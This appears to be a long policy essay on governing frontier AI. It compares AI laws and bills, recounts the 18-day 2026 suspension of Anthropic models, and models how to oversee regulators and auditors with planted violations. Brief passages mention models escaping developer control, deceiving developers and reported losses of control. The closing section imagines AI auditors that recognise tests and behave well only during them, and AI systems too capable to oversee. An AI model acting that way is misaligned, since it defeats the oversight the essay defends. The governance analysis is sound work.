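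The remaining decision is when to allow full publication. In the United States the developer decides, and in August the White House's voluntary framework reportedly did not cover open models. Most models are too weak to justify any restriction, and their developers should stay free to publish them. If independent tests find a model dangerous, the governing body's boards should decide, with the six votes out of nine that an irreversible step requires. The boards should compare the model with those already public, and examine the first model with a given ability much more closely than the tenth, because withholding the tenth would protect almost nobody.

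## Regulation as a partial answer

A governing body's boards can vote to keep a dangerous model's weights private, but a developer may ignore them unless a law obliges it to comply. Regulation, unlike open release, can impose duties before anything goes wrong, give officials a right to inspect, and penalise a company that refuses. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff of California argued in October that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind rivals that do not. Goodwill can't solve this problem, but a rule that binds all of them removes much of that risk, at least within one country.

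### Three forms in use

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models on the European market, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Models above 10^26 training operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services | None |
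| Powers | Demand documents, test models, order corrections, restrict or withdraw a model | Receive reports and sue | None |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026, with first deadlines on 31 December |

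The European law applies to foreign companies as well as European ones. Every developer it covers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the weights against theft. The largest training runs behind released Chinese models exceeded this threshold, using about twice as much computation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

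Europe's main regulatory gap is inside the laboratory, because the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the July attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

SB 53 is lighter. It makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and protect whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the government checks what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Because companies are punished mainly for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less. SB 53, as passed in 2025, also treated a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone died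 or was injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Many of OpenAI's roughly 80 losses of control may not have qualified. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The penalties differ even more than the duties. OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion in September, according to NDTV Profit, so the European maximum would be about $2.1 billion. The Californian maximum for one violation is $1 million, less than eight minutes of that revenue. If a company expects a 50% chance of getting caught, the European fine deters violations worth up to about $1 billion to the company, and the Californian fine those worth up to $500,000.

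California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court orders the state seeks would therefore matter much more than the fines.

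California may soon go further. It recently passed laws that set up independent organisations to assess models and a public registry of AI auditors. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing from training onwards and order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It would do so by capping the computing power a company may give to AI systems doing AI research, Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He notes that none of these proposals is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

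The White House accord is much weaker. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but nothing in it obliges anyone to do so. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, and that some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised.

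CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December each signatory agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, when its board committee should also have met. Outsiders will at least be able to notice a missed deadline. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, based on the 120 days given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

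A separate executive order from June invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), earlier drafts specified 90 days, and the final order contains no criteria for choosing those partners. A company with friends in government might therefore get early access when its competitor does not.

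### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The table lists the main proposals.

| Bill | Who would test models | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Introduced on 3 December |
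| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models | Revised by its Democratic sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | In committee since July, bipartisan |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the first three bills. The Act would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. Open models now match closed ones after about three months, so the best closed model on the day the bill passed would probably have an open equivalent more than a year before those measures applied.

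The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but that attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Defying an emergency order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. OpenAI takes in about $190 million a day, so it could in principle defy the order and pay the penalty with about 10% of its revenue.

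*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so four Republicans would have to agree. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strong federal law is possible in 2027, but it probably depends on Trump changing his mind.

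### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had privately shared with a few congressional offices. It would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside evaluation. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

Anthropic's proposed bill gave the government only a narrow power to stop a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Baker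 Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far had caused damage on that scale. A judge could still grant an order, because the test concerns future harm, but officials would have to convince the judge that harm greater than any disclosed so far was imminent.

Much of the criticism concerned state law, because the bill would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, said the bill did too little to protect the public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of giving up important state laws in return for transparency and little enforcement. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, instead warned that the bill's low threshold for calling a system "frontier" could hurt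 start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but found it much weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He saw a possible justification for the weaker shutdown provisions, since a president who disliked a company could abuse an emergency power. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, because the federal government had made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against such abuse, but the judge should be able to confirm an order within days after it takes effect, because making the department wait for a ruling gives a dangerous model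 more time to cause harm.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that Congress should override state law only if it sets a very strong federal standard. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise that part. The company also said it would look at ways to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient evaluator. The bill let developers pay their evaluators, and an evaluator who fears losing a client has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy.

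On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined much tougher legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his proposal includes risk assessments before training, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be banned.

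### Regulation against the four tests

A national regulator fails the decentralisation criterion because one government can dictate its decisions. The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. A developer that won over the president might not need anyone else's support. The European Union partly meets the criterion. No member state can give the Commission orders, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so it can block enforcement by not acting.

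State laws reduce this danger, and for that reason it matters whether a federal law sets a minimum or replaces what the states have done. Suppose that a developer has a 20% chance of capturing any one regulator. If federal law overrides the states, capturing one agency is enough. If California, New York and Illinois keep their own rules, and the captures are independent, the chance of capturing all four regulators is

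0.2^4 = 0.16%

The true figure would be higher because the same companies lobby in all four places, and no state can do everything a federal agency can. Still, the latest versions of the three bills would leave stronger state laws alone, whereas the FRONTIER Act's original version would have barred states from adding new duties in several areas. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned in June that if Congress cancels state laws immediately but federal testing methods take years to develop, nobody will be regulating in between.

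Accountability is the requirement that regulation meets best. Courts can overturn a regulator's decisions, and legislatures can demand its records, question its leaders and change its powers. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. However, these checks work better against a regulator that is too strict than one that is too lenient. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

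Regulation is only partly durable. President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to report their largest training runs, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute is harder to repeal, but a new administration can stop enforcing it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI rules must survive changes of Congress and president, and that only a law written by both parties could do so. Obernolte, however, has not signed on to Trahan's revised version.

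Regulation also reaches only some developers. An American law would bind the companies that train most frontier models but would not stop a training run in China. The European Union can set conditions for foreign developers that sell there. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is too high to cover any Chinese model released by late October, even if its developer does business in the state.

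### Whether the rules protect large companies

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits and paperwork, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and less than 0.03% for one earning $70 billion. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observed that the compulsory pre-release testing OpenAI called for would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has warned about such "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

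The companies may believe what they say about safety and still benefit from regulation. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, considers many of their fears genuine but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have little to protect them from cheaper rivals.

The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts summarises it, would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, whose coverage depends on research spending. This answers most of the objection, because a start-up would pay nothing and a challenger spending $1 billion on research could afford another $20 million.

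Exemptions can also let dangerous models through. The Kill Switch Act covers a system only if it both cost more than $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer that gives its weights away may never earn that much, however capable the model is. Legislators should therefore base paperwork requirements on a company's size, but base the power to stop a release on independent tests of the model. The regulator could pay for those tests for small developers.

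### Open release and regulation compared

| | Open release | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralisation | Partial: nobody controls the copies, but one developer decides whether to publish | Fail for a national regulator, partial for the EU |
| External accountability | Fail: nobody can question anonymous users | Pass: courts and legislatures can intervene |
| Durability | Partial: copies last, but their developer cannot correct them | Partial: laws can adapt, but elections can undo them |
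| Global reach | Fail: safeguards work only where users keep them | Partial: binds developers at home and those selling there |
| Speed | Immediate once a developer publishes, about three months behind closed models | Over five years from proposal to fines in the EU, about one year from bill to law in force in California |
| Reversibility | None once people have copied the weights | High, for good rules as well as bad ones |

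Regulation can supply some of the accountability that open release lacks by requiring developers to test a model and warn defenders before publishing its weights. Open release, in turn, offers some protection against a captured regulator. If an agency approves a dangerous open model, a university can repeat the tests and publish the results without anyone's permission. With a closed model, the university needs access from the developer or the agency, and either may have something to hide.

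Regulation and open release conflict most directly over shutdowns. California's recommendations would require developers to be able to switch off their models, which is impossible once other people have copies. Applied strictly, that rule would bar the developers it covers from publishing weights. Such a ban may be right for the most dangerous models, but a legislature should debate it openly and say which capabilities trigger it, so that a rule about emergency procedures doesn't end open release by accident.

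Neither the EU's AI Act nor the release of open weights does much to restrain a government that builds or uses frontier AI itself. The Act exempts military and national security uses, and an army can download open weights like anyone else. Neither can produce a decision that takes effect in both the United States and China. If European officials ordered a Chinese model off their market, the developer could still train its successor in Shanghai, and people in Paris could still run the copies they had already downloaded.

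## Who oversees the regulators

A law can oblige developers to obey a regulator, but then somebody has to check the regulator, and somebody else has to check whoever does that. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took this old problem as the subject of his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*

### From a ladder to a circle

Hurwicz helped to found mechanism design, the study of which rules would lead self-interested people to a desired result. Such rules work only if somebody enforces them. In his Nobel lecture, he treated the enforcers as players in the same game, who can break rules like anyone else. A second enforcer can watch the first but faces the same temptations, and however many a designer adds, nobody is watching the last one.

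The chain of oversight could end with someone who enforces the rules out of conviction. Every institution depends partly on such people, but a designer can't count on finding one for each of the next 50 years. The main alternative is to have the bodies check one another in a circle, so that none is at the top. For example, the governing body's inspectors could check whether member states keep to the rules, the states could jointly appoint the judges of its tribunal, and the tribunal could overturn the inspectors' decisions.

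A circle gives better protection if each body has more than one checker. Suppose again that a developer has a 20% chance of capturing each body, independently of the others. If a captured body has one checker, the chance that the developer has captured the checker too is 20%. With two checkers, the chance that it has captured both is 4%.

Members of a circle can also protect one another without any developer's help. Inspectors might overlook a state's violation because that state helps choose the judges who review their work. Outsiders, such as the public advocate, should therefore be able to start a case against any body in the circle.

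### Planting violations to test the monitor

Even an honest monitor may not work very hard. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, by Buechel and Muehlheusser, points out that outsiders often see only how many violations a monitor detects. A low number could mean that people are behaving well or that the monitor is barely looking.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when checking takes effort and only the monitor sees the result. In a simplified version of his model, the monitor's employer secretly plants some violations and pays the monitor for reporting them.

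Let c be the monitor's cost of checking a case, p the share of cases with a planted violation, R the reward for a correct report and F the penalty for a false one. The monitor's average earnings per case depend on what it does:

| What the monitor does | Average earnings per case |
|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | pR − c |
| Never checks and reports nothing | 0 |
| Never checks and reports a violation every time | pR − (1 − p)F |

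Checking pays better than staying silent if

R > c/p

If a check costs c = $100 and the principal plants violations in p = 5% of cases, the reward for finding one must exceed $2,000. Without a penalty for false accusations, the monitor could collect every reward by accusing everyone without checking. For checking to pay better, the penalty F must exceed c/(1 − p), or just over $105.

The average cost stays the same however rarely the principal plants a violation. A reward of $2,000 in one case out of 20 averages $100 a case, which just covers the cost of checking. If the principal plants violations in only 1% of cases, the reward has to rise to $10,000. The principal can make the planted share as small as it likes but not zero, so this method gets close to perfect compliance without reaching it.

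The calculation assumes that the monitor cares only about average earnings, that a check always finds any violation present, and that everyone else obeys the rules. If a check found only 80% of violations, the reward would have to exceed $2,500. The monitor must also be unable to recognise the planted cases, or it could check only those. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG did something similar when they obtained secret lists of the audits that its American regulator planned to inspect and improved the paperwork beforehand. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because of this.

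Bribery is a further difficulty, because a company that offers a bribe reveals that its violation is real. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies an inspector who can take money to destroy evidence, and finds that the inspector's employer can gain by secretly varying the inspector's rewards at random. A company that does not know whether its inspector would earn $2,000 or $20,000 for reporting it does not know how much to offer. Whether random rewards are the best policy depends on what other private information each side has.

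A planted case for an AI auditor could be a safety report with a false test result, or a harmless model trained to hide a particular skill. A cooperating company could test data-centre inspectors by running a harmless training job without declaring it. A test of a regulator should continue after the regulator finds the danger, because it may still fail to act. The testers could let the case run until officials had drafted a stop order or missed the deadline for one.

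Planted cases would also make detection figures easier to interpret. Suppose an auditor reports five real violations in a year. If it also found 16 of 20 planted ones, it probably detects about 80% of violations, and the true number is around six. If it found only four of the 20, the true number is around 25.

Planting violations tests auditors only on the kinds of violation that somebody has thought to plant. The testers also seem to need oversight, since a dishonest tester could warn the auditor or lie about the results. To prevent lying, testers could give a court a sealed list of the planted cases before the audits, to be opened publicly afterwards. To limit leaks, several testers could each plant a few cases without knowing about the others'.

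### Six practical overseers

Real regulators have several kinds of overseer, with different powers and weaknesses.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can impose | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Evidence from the parties, and records that a judge orders them to produce | Suspension or cancellation of a decision | They wait for somebody to sue, and often defer to governments on security |
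| Legislatures | Documents and testimony, under legal compulsion if necessary | New laws, smaller budgets, sometimes dismissal | The governing party may protect its own officials |
| Inspectors general | Most of an agency's internal records | Nothing directly, though they publish findings and refer crimes to prosecutors | Officials can ignore them, and a president can dismiss them |
| Peer review between states | What a country shows to visiting experts | Public warnings, which other countries may act on | Reviewers may spare powerful countries |
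| Accreditation of auditors | An auditor's methods and a sample of its files | Loss of the right to audit | Good paperwork can hide bad audits |
| The press | Public records and leaks | Embarrassment | Secrecy, and readers who lose interest |

Inspectors general investigate American government agencies from within, and some already stage violations to test whether their agencies catch them. In 2015, undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. The acting head of the screening agency lost that job within days. But inspectors general are easy to remove. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night in January 2025. A federal judge ruled eight months later that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

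Peer review works well in aviation because other countries can act on the results. In 2015 auditors from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, found serious faults in how Thailand supervised its airlines, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. A governing body for AI could copy this by sending experts to examine each national regulator. Other members could then refuse to rely on approvals from a regulator that did badly.

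The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, sends officials from some countries to assess others. Countries fear being put on its public list of places with weak controls because banks become wary of listed countries. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies, but the task force did not list it. An AI body would also be tempted to spare a member like the United States, so a bad enough mark should lead to a listing automatically unless a majority of members votes against it.

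Accreditation can remove bad auditors, but it does not change who pays the rest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. This is the best evidence for assigning AI evaluators instead of letting developers pick them, although measuring a factory's pollution is easier than evaluating an AI model.

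The press can sometimes judge results when a regulator or court cannot examine the method. Wisconsin's highest court could not check the secret sentencing software COMPAS, but reporters at ProPublica compared its predictions with what defendants later did. As Rost recounts, they found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be falsely labeled high-risk. Reporters can do this only if somebody records outcomes and lets them see the records.

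### Eighteen days in June 2026

The hardest case for these overseers is an urgent order that is based on secret evidence. One such order led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models in June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as a public version of its Mythos model, with safeguards against its use for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

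#### What evidence the government gave

The order followed a private complaint. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary. Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it and rents computers to it, so Amazon's motives are hard to guess.

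Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

The administration described a much more serious problem. David Sacks said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

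Lutnick's letter gave another reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) also mentions a single-source account that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company. Hoefer notes that at least one security researcher who saw the original findings considered them defensive research.

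These reasons call for different evidence and remedies. A specialist could test a bypass technique in an afternoon, but would need intelligence reports to judge whether Chinese spies had used Mythos. Rasser objects that the government published no written record and that no independent party validated the claim.

#### Who could review it

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the government does not publish such letters. The public learned what this one contained because Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published the text the next day.

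Lawyers could then compare the order with its stated legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. It also questions whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had for years treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but saw no standards for using the power.

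A court would have had trouble going further. The export control statute, as published on the US government's govinfo site, exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary judicial review provisions, which let judges strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary. A challenger could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but a judge could rule on those arguments without deciding whether the technical evidence was sound.

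Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian developers work from Canada, sued on 23 June, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. No judge ruled on the evidence for the order or its legal basis.

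#### How it ended

The department eased the limits on Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote in the letter ending the controls that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the company also added safeguards and gave the government wider early access to its models.

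AI Central's newsletter *Reauthorized* explains this differently, reporting that Anthropic spent two weeks showing that the technique worked equally well on an older Claude model, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Perhaps Lutnick was right to act and the new safeguards removed the danger, or perhaps he shut down two models over something their competitors could also do. The public still cannot tell which, because nobody outside the dispute examined the evidence.

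Courts can review security claims, though in a related dispute the review took months and the judges disagreed. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. A federal judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures while the case continued. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, and wrote that national security "is not a blank check", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. But in September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in Anthropic's parallel case, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports.

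#### What would have helped

Rasser proposes a new agency with a legal duty to explain itself. It would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then issue a temporary order proportionate to the danger. For a narrow bypass, for example, the order might require only a software fix and closer monitoring. Independent experts would have to validate the claim, and the order would lapse unless the agency issued a written determination within 30 days. Courts would review its orders, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would review the agency.

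This would have been a great improvement, but its 30-day deadline for a written determination is too long. The June order lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before the determination was due. A governing body should have to write down its reasons and evidence on the day it issues an order, and show the secret parts to its tribunal within three days. Customers should be able to challenge the order too, because the developer may be afraid of angering its regulator. The tribunal should also be able to finish a case after the body withdraws an order. Otherwise the body could avoid an unfavourable ruling by withdrawing the order just before the tribunal rules.

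### When no overseer can follow the evidence

In June the main obstacle was secrecy, and a specialist with access to the evidence could have tested much of it. Rost worries about a future in which access would not be enough, because the overseers could not understand the evidence.

When one check on an institution fails, another can normally make up for it. For example, even if a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still hold it to account because they can see whether inflation is on target. If an AI system were far more capable than its overseers, they could not follow its published reasoning, judge its answers or tell when it deserved a penalty. These checks would fail together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system.

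Suppose that each of six independent overseers has a 50% chance of catching a bad decision. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98%

If the evidence is too difficult for all of the overseers in 30% of cases, the chance falls to about 69%, and a seventh overseer of the same kind would raise it by less than one percentage point. Money would be better spent helping the existing overseers understand the evidence.

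Rost developed this argument for a hypothetical superintelligent authority, and the evidence that it already applies is weak. When he rated six existing arrangements, he found more strain where the AI was more capable. But the arrangements for the most capable systems also included the weakest design, developers' voluntary commitments, so poor design could explain the result. He made all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

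The most hopeful reply is that overseers will have AI tools too. Rost accepts that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models, and that several AI systems with different objectives might check one another. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. For example, a judge's technical adviser may be unable to discover a new software weakness but can run the code written to exploit it and see whether it works.

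AI auditors would also be more practical to test with planted violations. If an auditor catches all of 300 randomly chosen planted violations, its overseers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. A human team could take years to work through 300 cases that an AI system might finish in days.

That confidence would not extend to new kinds of violation, or to an AI auditor that recognised the tests and was careful only during them. If the regulator, the tribunal and the legislature all used the same model, they would share its mistakes. They should use systems from different developers and never let a developer's system judge that developer's own models. When these systems disagree and no person can work out why, the governing body should not allow a release it cannot reverse.
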